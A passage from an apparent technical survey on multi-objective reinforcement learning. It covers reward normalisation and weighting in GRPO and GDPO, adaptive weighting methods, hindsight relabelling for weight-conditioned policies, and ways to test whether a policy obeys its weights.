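| Length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the conditional reward, GDPO produced a model that was more accurate than the original and far less wordy, though its accuracy stayed at 93.9% on MATH, an easier set of problems, and fell slightly on another set, Minerva. The weight also became a more useful control, because lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong answers under both methods.

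The two GDPO rows also help explain the earlier lack of response. The conditional reward gave 4.6 points more accuracy and 12.1 points more overlong answers. A plain weighted sum is therefore higher for the model with fewer overlong answers whenever the length weight is above 0.38. This fits the sweep, where a length weight of 0.5 changed little and 0.25 had a clear effect. The GRPO rows give a threshold of about 0.11, which fits less well. Both thresholds are rough because the models were trained on other problems.

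A conditional reward changes the goal as well as the training. If brevity is rewarded only in correct answers, a wrong answer gets no credit for being short, although a user still has to wait and pay for it. Someone also has to choose the condition. Ye and colleagues rewarded good language only if a caption was between half and twice as long as a reference caption. Raising the upper limit to three times the reference length increased the score for correctness and completeness from 52.0 to 54.0, but lowered the judge preference score from −19.0 to −62.7. Also removing the lower limit cut the average caption length from 313 to 80.

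### What a weight prices after normalisation

Normalising each reward separately also changes what its weight means. In GDPO, one extra unit of a reward adds w/σ to the advantage, where w is the reward's weight and σ is its standard deviation within the group. The weight therefore sets how much the advantage rises per standard deviation of the reward, not per unit. This follows from the formulas, but Liu and colleagues did not test it separately.

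Suppose two rewards have the same weight w and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.1. If each reward is divided by its standard deviation, a unit of the first adds 2w to the total and a unit of the second adds 10w. One unit of the second is then worth five of the first, although nobody chose that exchange rate.

A yes-or-no reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half of the answers earn it and about 0.1 when 99% do. If correctness and length have equal weights and each is divided by its standard deviation, with 0.5 for correctness and 0.1 for length, breaking the length limit counts as much as five wrong answers. Earlier in training, when only half of the answers met the limit, it would have counted as much as one. The penalty for a violation therefore grows as violations become rarer, even though the stated weights stay the same. In practice, small groups limit this effect. With 16 answers,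 the lowest standard deviation that still provides a signal is about 0.24, when one answer breaks the limit, and that violation counts about twice as much as a wrong answer.

This resembles swing weighting, except that in swing weighting a person knows the range and judges how much it matters. In GDPO, the range is how much the current model's answers vary, which differs between questions and over time. A designer could restore a fixed weight per unit of reward by multiplying each weight by the standard deviation, but that would undo the normalisation.

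He and colleagues point out a related problem when the model has almost mastered a reward. In their example, four answers differ by only ±0.05 on the nearly mastered reward, and normalisation turns this noise into ±1.41. On the other reward, one answer stands out with a normalised score of 1.73, while the rest get −0.58. If that answer has the low score on the nearly mastered reward, its total is 1.73 − 1.41 = 0.32. An ordinary answer with the high score gets 1.41 − 0.58 = 0.83, so training wrongly favours the ordinary answer.

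### Weights that change during training

Adaptive weighting deliberately changes the influence of rewards. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two methods in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* and tested both mainly on a mathematics model with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity.

Their hypervolume-guided method starts from weights that a person sets. After each update, a program tests the model on separate problems and calculates how much the result adds to the hypervolume of the best combinations of scores so far. It then multiplies every reward in the next step by

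0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(gain in hypervolume)

The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1, so the factor is 0.5 when the model has found nothing new and approaches 2 after a large gain. The method changes how strongly the model learns at each step but keeps the ratios between the person's weights, so the trade-offs between rewards stay the same.

With REINFORCE, an older algorithm, this improved the average of all three measures under two of the three weight settings that Lu and colleagues tried. Under equal weights, accuracy and clarity got worse. The results with GRPO are harder to interpret because, as He and colleagues note, its normalisation cancels any constant factor, so multiplying every reward by the same number should change nothing. Yet Lu and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% in one setting and fell to 82.5% in another. Chance or some detail outside the formula may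 explain these differences.

Their gradient-based method doesn't use a person's preferences. A gradient is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise a reward fastest. At each step, the method:

- calculates a gradient for each reward and adds the gradients together;
- measures each reward's influence, which is the dot product of its own gradient with that sum;
- multiplies each weight by an exponential function of the influence, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.

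A reward therefore gains weight if its gradient is large and points the same way as the others. Suppose two rewards have gradients of 2 and −1 along a line. The gradients sum to 1, so the rewards' influences are also 2 and −1. If the method multiplies each weight by e to the power of 0.1 times the reward's influence, then rescales the weights to sum to 1, equal weights become 0.57 and 0.43 after one step, and 0.95 and 0.05 after ten identical steps. Lu and colleagues shrink the steps over time and prove that the ratio between any two weights then stays bounded.

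With GRPO, the gradient-based method matched the best fixed setting on accuracy, at 83.6%, while cutting the average answer from 831 to 650 tokens and slightly improving clarity. The weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight taken from it went to accuracy. The method reached its best trade-offs about six training steps sooner on average, out of roughly 70.

SAW, which He and colleagues published in June 2026, avoids the extra computation of separate gradients. It divides each reward's standard deviation across the batch by its average, then sets the weights in proportion to these ratios. If a whole batch looked like their four-answer example, with the mastered reward averaging 0.95, that reward would get a weight of about 0.02 and the other about 0.98, so the noise would no longer determine which answer scored highest.

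When GDPO and SAW are combined, GDPO divides by the standard deviation and SAW multiplies by it, so these steps roughly cancel if the spread within groups is similar to the spread across the batch. A unit of each reward then counts in inverse proportion to that reward's average. For example, a reward that averages 0.9 counts a third as much per unit as one that averages 0.3.

| Overall tool-calling accuracy | GRPO | GRPO + gradient-based | GRPO + SAW | GDPO | GDPO + gradient-based | GDPO + SAW |
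|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | 32.6% | 33.4% | 33.5% | 33.8% | 33.9% | 34.0% |
| 3B model | 36.3% | 35.6% | 36.4% | 35.6% | 36.4% | 36.6% |

SAW's gains range from 0.1 to 1.0 points. He et al. averaged four evaluations of the trained models, which doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. On a summarisation task, SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. Its clearest advantage is that it added less than 3% to the time per training step, while the gradient-based method added 159% to 189%.

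He and colleagues tested SAW with only two rewards. SAW also needs positive averages, so rewards that can be negative have to be shifted upwards, and the size of the shift affects the weights. If a reward has a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 2, adding 3 to every score reduces the ratio of standard deviation to average from 0.5 to 0.2, although the answers haven't changed.

Adaptive weights help less when the objectives conflict. Lu and colleagues also tried Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found that shorter answers consistently meant lower accuracy. They report that their methods gave limited gains there, and leave open how to decide which objective should have priority.

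### Comparison with tuned fixed weights

To show that changing the weights during training is useful, an adaptive method has to beat the best fixed weights, not just an arbitrary set. Lu et al. compared theirs with three fixed settings, with brevity weights of 0.25, 0.333 and 0.375. Their gradient-based method settled at about 0.2, below all three, so a fixed weight of 0.2 might have done as well. He et al. used equal weights as their fixed baseline.

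Researchers have studied this question more thoroughly in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks and training minimises a weighted sum of their errors. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese. They varied the fixed weight on French from 10% to 90% and plotted the resulting trade-off curve. Every adaptive method they tried produced a result on that curve, and in most runs the adaptive weights barely changed.

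When Romanian, which had far less training data, replaced Chinese, fixed weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages. The adaptive methods chose nearly equal weights and did significantly worse.

Xin and colleagues attribute many of the gains other papers report to poorly tuned baselines. Using a coarse set of learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed, so repeating a run with several seeds can make a difference look more reliable than it is. Calculating separate gradients also cut training speed from about 12 steps per second to 5. A network with four times as many layers and ordinary fixed weights ran at about the same speed and improved the whole trade-off curve.

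Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, reached a similar conclusion without tuning the weights. They minimised a plain sum of the errors, with standard techniques to prevent overfitting and stabilise training. No specialised method consistently beat this approach, including on a reinforcement learning benchmark.

More recently, Gama and Grassi (2025) found in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* that the specialised methods clearly beat equal weights on harder problems. For example, a network that predicted 11 properties of molecules did 136% worse than separate networks when the weights were equal, and 54% worse with the best specialised method. But it also did 54% worse with fixed weights, which Gama and Grassi got by running an adaptive method and averaging the values it settled on.

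Adaptive methods may therefore be most useful for finding good fixed weights. A full search over 11 weights would be impractical, and *AutoScale* (2025) describes finding good weights efficiently as the main open problem for fixed weighting. Fixed weights can also be less stable. One set that Gama and Grassi extracted gave results between 50% and 95% worse than separate networks.

These studies don't settle the matter for language models, because most of them use supervised learning, where the correct outputs are known and don't depend on what the model tries. In reinforcement learning, the weights also affect which answers the model writes, and so what it can learn from next. Changing the weights during training may therefore help in a way that most of the multi-task studies couldn't detect.

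Lu and colleagues also argue for changing weights on the grounds that fixed ones can't reach the non-convex parts of a Pareto front. But each update still follows a weighted sum, so changing the weights, like using a multiplier in constrained training, can't make training settle on C.

### What the adapted weights measure

Each of these methods responds to a gain in hypervolume, the size and alignment of gradients, or the relative spread of rewards, all of which designers can calculate without asking anyone what they want.

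Two companies with opposite priorities would get the same weights from SAW if they used the same model, data and reward functions, and set no priority weights of their own. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, the drop in the brevity weight to 0.2 reflected how quickly the model had learned to be brief. It wasn't evidence that users care little about long answers.

The gradient-based rule can work against an important objective. If a safety reward conflicts with several helpfulness rewards, its gradient opposes most of the sum, so the rule may reduce its weight. This can happen even when people consider safety the most important reward, because the calculation doesn't include their priorities.

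The designer still needs the weights that people have stated to judge the finished model, whatever weights training used. The designer can apply them to the rewards before any normalisation, on questions the model didn't train on. The choice of weights can change which method looks best. Xin and colleagues found that one adaptive method ranked above two others when French had 90% of the weight, but below them when the languages counted equally.

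Lu and colleagues report a similar case with an algorithm called RLOO. One fixed setting gave 83.0% accuracy, answers of 824 tokens and a clarity score of 0.94, while their gradient-based method gave 82.0%, 701 tokens and 0.98. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much accuracy someone would give up for shorter, clearer answers.

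## Training one policy that accepts any weights

Friedman and Fontaine proposed a weight-conditioned policy that must work for infinitely many weight vectors. Training separately under each one would take far too long, so their method has to make every piece of experience useful for many weights at once.

### Relabelling a stored step

Many learning algorithms keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps that they reuse for training. Each record holds a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. Researchers usually treat the reward as part of the environment, so the algorithm learns what a step earns only by taking it. Friedman and Fontaine argue that this restriction is unnecessary, because the designer wrote the reward function and can give it to the algorithm. The algorithm can then work out what a past step would have earned under other weights.

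Suppose one step of a journey takes 1 unit of time and uses 0.4 units of fuel, so the reward vector is (−1, −0.4). Under weights of (0.8, 0.2), the reward is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.88. Under (0.3, 0.7), it is −0.3 − 0.28 = −0.58. Changing the weights doesn't change how the vehicle moved in this step, so the two records differ only in their weights and reward.

At every step, the method:

- draws k weight vectors at random, with all weight vectors equally likely;
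- stores a copy of the step for each one, with those weights and the recomputed reward;
- trains two neural networks on batches of stored records, giving the weights to both.

One of the networks is the policy π(s, w), which takes the state s and the weights w and returns an action. The other is the value network Q(s, a, w), which estimates the total weighted reward that will follow if the system takes action a and then acts on the policy. For each record, training moves the value network's estimate towards

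target = w·r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′, w), w)

where w·r is the weighted reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. If the value network predicts −17 from the next state under (0.8, 0.2) and −12 under (0.3, 0.7), and there is no discounting, the targets for the two copies are −17.88 and −12.58. Training also adjusts the policy network towards actions that the value network rates more highly under the same weights.

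A system with only a few possible actions doesn't need a policy network, because it can compare the value of every action. That isn't possible when the action is a continuous quantity such as an acceleration. Friedman and Fontaine present training the policy network to handle different weights as their main advance over earlier methods, which trained only the value function to do so.

### Why relabelling needs off-policy learning

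Relabelling requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. When the weights favour speed, the policy will accelerate hard, but the relabelled copy of that step may carry weights under which it would have coasted. The formula above takes only that single step from the record and estimates the rest of the episode from what the policy would do under the new weights.

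On-policy algorithms such as GRPO learn from the results of the current policy's own choices. The total reward of the hurried episode would mislead them about the fuel-saving policy, because that policy would have behaved differently. They can still train a weight-conditioned policy without relabelling. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a system in which each step trains the policy only under the weights in force when that step was collected.

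Friedman and Fontaine adapted relabelling from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), by Andrychowicz and colleagues, which deals with tasks where a system must reach a goal. The reward is 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, so a system that never reaches its goal learns very little. The method therefore stores the failed attempt again with a goal that the system did reach. It needs an off-policy algorithm, a known reward function and a way to choose the substitute goals. Friedman and Fontaine kept this structure but replaced the goal with a weight vector, and they chose the substitutes at random rather than from what the system had achieved.

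### The best way to move a particle

In the test problem, a particle on a line starts at −90 and has to reach 0. At each step, the system chooses an acceleration u between −1 and 1. The reward for time is −1 per step until the particle arrives, and the reward for fuel is −|u|. The problem can be solved by hand, at least in continuous time and without discounting.

The fuel used equals the total change in speed. Speeding up to v and then stopping uses 2v, however gently the particle accelerates and brakes. For a given top speed, accelerating as hard as possible therefore uses no extra fuel, and the particle arrives sooner. The best plan is to accelerate fully, coast, and then brake fully. This agrees with control theory. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives full acceleration followed by full braking as the fastest plan, and *Design and Application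 of Energy-saving Sub-Optimal Sliding Mode Control* (2025) describes periods with the control switched off as a feature of fuel-saving plans.

The only choice left is how long to accelerate. If the particle accelerates for a time t, its top speed is also t. It covers t²/2 while speeding up and t²/2 while braking, and coasts the remaining 90 − t² at speed t, which takes 90/t − t. So

- total time = 2t + 90/t − t = t + 90/t
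- fuel = 2t
- weighted cost = w1·(t + 90/t) + w2·2t

The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to t is zero:

w1·(1 − 90/t²) + 2·w2 = 0, which gives t = √(90·w1/(w1 + 2·w2))

| Weight on time, w1 | Accelerate for | Coast for | Total time | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 133.2 | 134.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 39.2 | 43.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 21.5 | 28.7 | 7.2 |
| 0.50 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 21.9 | 11.0 |
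| 0.75 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 19.6 | 14.7 |
| 1.00 | 9.5 | 0 | 19.0 | 19.0 |

Going from equal weights to full weight on time saves only 2.9 units of time and uses 8 more units of fuel. Unlike in the four-policy task, the best behaviour changes gradually with the weight and the front has no dents, so every efficient combination of time and fuel is optimal for some weight.

### What the trained agent did

Friedman and Fontaine trained one agent and compared it with the optimum across the range of weights. As the weight on time increased, the agent correctly arrived sooner and used more fuel, except at w1 = 0.

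When fuel mattered more, however, the agent lowered its peak acceleration rather than learning to coast. A rough calculation shows that this wastes fuel. A particle that accelerates steadily for half the distance and brakes steadily for the rest needs an acceleration of 0.75 to arrive in 21.9 units of time, and it uses 16.4 units of fuel. The optimal plan takes the same time and uses 11.0. Friedman and Fontaine say that the agent came close to the optimum, so it presumably did better than this calculation suggests. They don't explain why it didn't coast, but an abrupt switch from full power to none may be hard for a network with a smooth output to learn.

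A policy can therefore respond to its weights in the right direction and still be inefficient at most of them. Plotting time and fuel against the weight shows the direction of the response, but detecting the inefficiency requires comparing the policy with a known optimum or a separately trained policy.

With no weight on time, the best plan is to stay still and use no fuel. The agent instead applied a small constant acceleration and never reached the goal, wasting fuel. Hardly anyone would choose that setting, since even a weight of 0.01 on time makes the optimal trip about seven times as long as the fastest one. But the failure suggests that the ends of the weight range need separate checks.

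In a harder version, the particle moved in two dimensions, with separate rewards for time and fuel along each axis. The two accelerations shared a limit of 1, because otherwise the task would have been two copies of the original. When the weight moved from fuel to time on one axis, the agent used more fuel and took less time on that axis, and neglected the other. Friedman and Fontaine conclude that it learned the correct policy for each weight vector. Their plots support a weaker claim, because they cover only cases with all the weight on one axis. They don't show how the agent behaves when all four rewards matter, which is what a user would probably want.

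They also varied k, the number of relabelled copies per step. The cost, averaged over all weights, was erratic but clearly lowest at k = 2. Too few copies give the agent too little variety in the weights, while too many crowd out the steps it actually took under the stated weights. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found k = 4 best for relabelling goals, so the right number seems to depend on the task.

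### The same idea at a reservoir

Relabelling with random weights is older than either of those papers. Castelletti, Pianosi and Restelli (2012), in *Tree-based Fitted Q-Iteration for Multi-Objective Markov Decision Problems*, started from a fixed set of recorded steps, made k copies of each with random weights, and recomputed the rewards. They then fitted a value function by repeating the update

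Q_new(s, a, w) = w·r + γ · max over a′ of Q_old(s′, a′, w)

The method evaluates each possible action with the value function and takes the one with the highest value, without using a policy network. It therefore suits problems with a short list of actions. In this case, the actions were amounts of water to release from a reservoir.

In a simulated reservoir with flooding and irrigation as its objectives, Castelletti and colleagues measured how far the results fell short of a near-optimal solution at 11 weights. With 10,000 recorded steps, the shortfall was 0.348 with one copy per step, 0.237 with two and 0.190 with five. Training a separate policy for each weight gave 0.208. More copies kept helping here, perhaps because the recorded steps already covered the reservoir's states and actions evenly and the copies didn't displace new experience. Five copies make the training set five times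 as large, so Castelletti and colleagues estimate that training one shared policy takes less computation than training separate ones only when someone wants more than about five weights.

The value estimates were good for weights near the middle of the range but inaccurate at the ends, a common weakness of the averaging decision trees they used. In their next study, they gave two of the copies of each step the extreme weights, 0 and 1, instead of random ones. Friedman and Fontaine's agent might have benefited from the same precaution.

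That study concerned Hoa Binh, a real dam in northern Vietnam that generates electricity and protects Hanoi from floods. Castelletti and colleagues trained on river flows from 1957 to 1978 and tested on flows from 1995 to 2004. The table gives the weighted scores in the test period, with seven copies per step for the shared value function.

| Weight on electricity | Separate policies | One shared value function |
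|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.106 | −0.076 |
| 0.1 | −0.071 | −0.053 |
| 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.081 |
| 0.7 | 0.173 | 0.138 |
| 0.9 | 0.284 | 0.233 |
| 1 | 0.339 | 0.336 |

The shared policy did better than the separate policies when flood control had most of the weight. The separate policies had scored higher on the training years, so they had probably overfitted to them. The shared policy did worse when electricity had most of the weight. Castelletti and colleagues explain that planning for electricity means looking about 200 days ahead, compared with about 10 for floods, and errors accumulate over the longer horizon. At a weight of 0.7, the shared policy did worse on both objectives than the dam's real operators, while the separately trained policy beat them on both. A single policy for all weights can therefore be a poor choice for someone who needs only one weighting.

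### One prediction for each objective

The methods described so far predict a single number, the weighted total. Abels, Roijers and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to predict a separate return for each objective. Their target is

target(w) = r + γ · Q(s′, a*, w), where a* is the action that maximises w·Q(s′, a′, w)

Here r and Q are vectors, and the weights serve only to pick the next action. In the four-policy task, D is best at both w = 0.4 and w = 0.6. A network that predicts vectors outputs (7, 6) both times, while one that predicts totals has to output 6.4 and then 6.6, so it must learn the effect of multiplying by the weights.

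Abels and colleagues studied weights that change during learning, such as market prices. Training only on the current weights makes a network forget how to act under earlier ones, while training on random weights slows its adjustment to new ones. They therefore train the network on each record using both the current weights and a randomly chosen set of past weights, and average the two errors.

The test environment was Minecart, a simulated world where a cart collects two kinds of ore, sells them and burns fuel. The weights include the ore prices, and the weight space divides into seven regions, each with a different best behaviour. The table gives the average regret per episode, which is the best possible weighted return minus the return obtained, so lower is better.

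| Network predicts | Weights used in training | Regret, rare large changes | Regret, frequent gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One return per objective | Current and random past | 0.253 | 0.222 |
| One return per objective | Current only | 0.347 | 0.221 |
| One return per objective | Random past only | 0.288 | 0.278 |
| Weighted total | Random past only | 0.338 | 0.435 |
| One return per objective, without weights as input | Current only | 0.324 | 0.398 |

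Of the two versions trained on random past weights, the one that predicted a vector did better in both conditions. Training on the current weights alone worked only when they changed often enough to provide variety. The version that predicts a weighted total is the closest to Friedman and Fontaine's method. Its poor result doesn't apply directly to a designer who trains first and deploys later, because Abels and colleagues counted regret during learning, and that designer cares only about final performance.

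They also found that relabelling can change the reward of a stored step but can't supply actions the agent never took. If the cart has spent weeks collecting one ore, the replay buffer may contain no episodes that are useful when the other becomes valuable. Abels and colleagues added a second buffer that keeps complete episodes with widely different returns. This cut regret from 0.253 to 0.180 when the weights changed rarely, but made little difference when they changed often.

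### Searching over weights as well as actions

Predicting vectors makes another improvement possible, which Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, call the envelope update. Its target is

target(w) = r + γ · Q(s′, a*, w*), where a* and w* together maximise w·Q(s′, a′, w′)

The search now covers the weights w′ given to the network as well as the actions, but the score always uses the weights w that the record is about. Suppose a half-trained network predicts C (8, 3) as its best result when given w = 0.5, which scores 5.5, but already predicts D (7, 6) when given w = 0.4. The update that Abels and colleagues use would train the network on C, because it uses only the predictions for 0.5. The envelope update also uses the prediction for 0.4 and trains the network on D, which scores 6.5 at w = 0.5. This wouldn't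 work with a network that predicts only totals, because its output for D at 0.4 would be 6.4, and that total can't be converted into a score for other weights.

Yang and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to the best possible score for every weight vector. Each update multiplies the largest difference in weighted scores between any two sets of predictions by at most γ. The predicted vectors can still differ where two policies tie, as A and D do at w = 2/3. The proof covers exact updates over all weights, but in practice a neural network approximates the values, and the search includes only the weight vectors sampled for the current batch.

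Training also combines two measures of error, one comparing the predicted and target vectors and the other comparing only their weighted scores. It starts with the vector error and gradually shifts to the score error, which Yang and colleagues introduced because the vector error alone was hard to minimise. At w = 0.5, (7, 6) and (6, 7) have the same weighted score, so starting with the score error could leave the network predicting the wrong returns.

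Yang and colleagues compared the envelope update with a version of the method by Abels and colleagues that also used relabelling. In one task, the system walks down a branching tree to one of 64 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients and each best for some weights. The envelope update scored 0.987, against 0.914 for the other method, on a measure of finding all the optimal fruits and no others. Its average weighted return was 2.65 against 2.38 in a dialogue task that trades success against brevity. In the video game Super Mario Bros. it was 321 against 163, though results varied widely over the five runs. The method by Castelletti and colleagues came last in the three tasks where it ran, but Yang and colleagues gave it a large linear model instead of the original decision trees.

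In NeurIPS's published reviews of the paper (2019), one reviewer found it hard to judge whether the gains over Abels and colleagues were significant or incremental. The final paper reports statistical tests for them. The same reviewer questioned the claim that theory shows the envelope update needs less experience. This objection is stronger, because the theorems guarantee convergence but not faster convergence than with the older update. Relabelling each step with more weight vectors takes more computation but, as the reviewer also pointed out, no extra interaction with the environment.

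Later systems combine these ideas. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses a value network that predicts one return per objective, as Abels and colleagues did, and a separate policy network that receives the weights, as Friedman and Fontaine did.

### Which weights to use for relabelling

Random weights spread training over the whole range, but many of them will suit a given episode badly. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) looks for a better match by drawing a set of candidate tasks, calculating what the episode would have earned on each, and keeping the task on which the episode ranks highest compared with earlier episodes. In navigation and robot-control tests, this led to better final performance than the alternatives, sometimes with a fifth of the experience.

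A simpler approach, closer to the original Hindsight Experience Replay, relabels an episode with the trade-off it achieved. An episode with returns of (7, 6) gets weights in the ratio 7 to 6. *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2026) used this together with random weights close to the requested ones. Hypervolume rose in five of six simulated walking and swimming tasks. For a humanoid robot, the average weighted return rose from 323 to 1,613.

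Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested relabeling with the achieved trade-off alone and got much worse results. It did harm in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and task, helped in one and made no clear difference in the other 16.

Any place a robot reaches is a valid goal, and the robot has shown how to reach it. The analogy with goals fails because an episode can be a poor example of how to act under the weights computed from its returns. In the four-policy task, an episode of C (8, 3) would get a weight of 8/11, or about 0.73, on the first objective. At that weight C scores 6.6, less than both D with 6.7 and A with 7.3. The usual formula also turns negative returns into weights of zero, so it would produce no usable weights in the particle task, where both rewards are penalties.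 Bonin and colleagues corrected this problem before running their main comparison, but the harm remained.

The relabelled rewards are still accurate, but relabelling can do harm because the value network then trains almost entirely on the few trade-offs that the agent happened to achieve. In the settings where it did harm, the policy's weighted return was more than 10% below the baseline's at 69% of weight vectors on average. In the task where Bonin and colleagues varied the proportion, relabelling half of the records did no harm, but relabelling all of them ruined the result. Mixing three parts of the requested weights with one part of the achieved trade-off restored normal performance in 16 of the 19 cases.

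This may explain the gains Shianifar and colleagues saw, since they kept many records with the requested weights and added others with nearby weights. Friedman and Fontaine's random weights also avoid the problem, because they don't depend on what the agent did. Bonin and colleagues note that *PD-MORL* (2022), a later weight-conditioned method, draws its weights the same way.

### Good behaviour at every weight

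A policy trained by any of these methods has learned, more or less well, what to do if a given weight vector is right. Training draws random weights, and drawing them all equally often doesn't mean that people are equally likely to want them. The 73,650 recorded steps from Hoa Binh, for example, contain a lot of information about how water levels respond to releases, but none about how much electricity Vietnam should give up to make a flood in Hanoi less likely.

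The choice of practice weights still matters because it determines where the policy gets the most training. If nearly all users care about time at least as much as fuel, a designer could draw most of the weights from that half of the range. The designer would be guessing what users want, and evidence from users could improve the guess. Yang and colleagues also use their trained network to estimate hidden weights from rewards, but they do this in a separate procedure after training the policy.

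A policy that accepts any weights also can't produce every trade-off. All of these methods score behaviour with a weighted sum, and no choice of weights gives the highest score to a policy in a dent of the front, such as C.

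## When a policy obeys the weights it is given

A network that receives reward weights as an input can still use them poorly. Friedman and Fontaine's agent changed its behaviour in the right direction as the weights changed, but it wasted fuel. Other agents hardly respond to the weights, or respond in the opposite direction. Controllability is how reliably a change in the weights produces the matching change in behaviour, and the scores that researchers usually report don't measure it.

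### Sweeping the weights

The most direct test is to run the trained policy at many weight settings across the full range and record the return on each objective separately. With two objectives, a policy that maximises the weighted sum never loses return on an objective when that objective's weight rises. In the four-policy task, for example, the first return rises from 0 to 7 to 10 as w increases, and the second falls from 10 to 6 to 0.

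With three or more objectives, the tester has to raise one weight at a time and keep the others in the same proportion to one another. Otherwise, an objective's return can fall when its weight rises, even if the system makes the best choice each time. Suppose only two policies exist, X with returns of (10, 10, 0) and Y with (0, 0, 10). Under weights of (0.3, 0.7, 0), X scores 10 and Y scores 0, so the system should choose X. Under (0.4, 0, 0.6), X scores 4 and Y scores 6, so it should choose Y. The weight on the first objective has gone up, but its return has dropped from 10 to 0.

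A sweep can miss inefficiency like that of Friedman and Fontaine's agent, so the tester can also train a few ordinary policies, each for a single weight setting, and compare their returns with those of the tested policy at the same settings. The sweep should also include weights not used in training, in case the policy works only at the settings it was trained on.

### Scores that miss disobedience

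Most papers instead report hypervolume or expected utility. Hypervolume is the area or volume that a policy's results cover. Expected utility is calculated by finding the best score that any of the policy's recorded results would get at each weight, then averaging those scores over all weights.

The table gives the hypervolume, measured from the point (−1, −1), of three weight-conditioned policies for the four-policy task. The first always behaves as it should for the weight w it is given, the second behaves like D whatever the weight, and the third behaves at w as it should at 1 − w.

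| Policy | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Average score at the requested weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys | 63 | 7.73 | 7.73 |
| Always D | 56 | 6.50 | 6.50 |
| Reads weights backwards | 63 | 7.73 | 3.18 |

The backwards policy matches the obedient one on both standard scores because neither calculation uses the record of which weights led to which result. The last column does, so it shows the reversal. But either disobedience or lack of skill can lower the score in that column. A policy that obeyed perfectly but collected 16% less of every reward would get the same 6.50 as the policy that always does D.

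*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* describes the same problem in trained agents. The researchers trained one agent that receives weights and two that don't, on versions of Tetris, Snake and a team battle game (MOBA) with three objectives each. The two that don't receive weights can't respond to them, so any useful measure of obedience should rank those agents below the first. The researchers ran the first agent at 30 evenly spaced weight settings and calculated the rank correlation between weight and return for each objective. The correlation is 1 if the returns rise in exactly the same order as the weights and −1 if the order is reversed. The table compares this agent with an ordinary one trained on a single reward.

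| Game | Hypervolume, with weights | Hypervolume, ordinary | Expected utility, with weights | Expected utility, ordinary | Rank correlations, with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 0.43 | 0.13 | 5.82 | 5.68 | combos 0.87, quick drops 0.73, rotation 0.70 |
| Snake | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.97 | 1.99 | food −0.16, corpses −0.66, death 0.96 |
| MOBA | 0.37 | 1.33 | 1.69 | 2.31 | death 0.52, experience 0.74, towers 0.06 |

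In Snake and the battle game, the agent that can't receive weights does better on both standard scores. The rank correlations are more informative. The Tetris agent obeyed all three weights. When the researchers switched the weights halfway through a game, it began rotating pieces much more often after a short delay. The Snake agent clearly obeyed only the weight on death. As the weight on corpses rose, the return for them fell, which the researchers suspect is due to a fault in the reward.

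The measure has weaknesses too. The 30 settings change all three weights together, so even a perfect agent could get a correlation below 1, as X and Y illustrate. The correlation also depends only on order, so an agent whose return rose only slightly at each step would still get a 1. And the researchers tested the best of 30 training runs for each agent, so a typical run may obey the weights less well.

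### Collecting data under one objective

Most weight-conditioned methods act under many different weights while they learn. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) tried acting under only one set. Their agent always pursues the original objective, and the program stores each part of the reward separately. About half of the training updates use the original reward. The others relabel stored steps with an altered reward, for example by multiplying each weight by a random factor between 1/4 and 4, and give the network a code for that reward.

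Their main aim was to improve performance on the original objective, and it rose by around 10% over a strong standard algorithm on 23 simulated control tasks, with no extra interaction. Performance fell when they removed the input that identifies the reward, so the network needs information about which objective each update is for.

The agent could also follow other requests. Nauman and colleagues asked a simulated cheetah to run at different speeds, a hopping robot to hold itself at different heights, and a walking humanoid to move under different penalties for its actions. They changed only the input, with no further training. The agent averaged 0.58 on these objectives, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary agent that had learned only the original objective. The 0.26 is a useful baseline because an agent can score that much while ignoring the request.

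Performance got worse as the request moved further from the original objective. The stored steps come from an agent pursuing one goal, so they contain few examples of behaviour that only a very different goal would reward. Abels and colleagues had the same difficulty with their mining cart.

The obvious remedy is to let the agent also act on the alternative objectives. When Nauman and colleagues tried this in the steering test, the agent did somewhat better on the alternatives, but it used three million steps instead of one million. They also compared the two approaches on 18 tasks, with 500,000 steps for each approach. The agent that explored under varied objectives did worse on the original objective than the agent that explored only under the original, though it still slightly beat the ordinary algorithm. In a separate comparison on ten tasks, a version of the method by Yang and colleagues,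 which explores under many weights, did slightly better on the alternatives and worse on the original.

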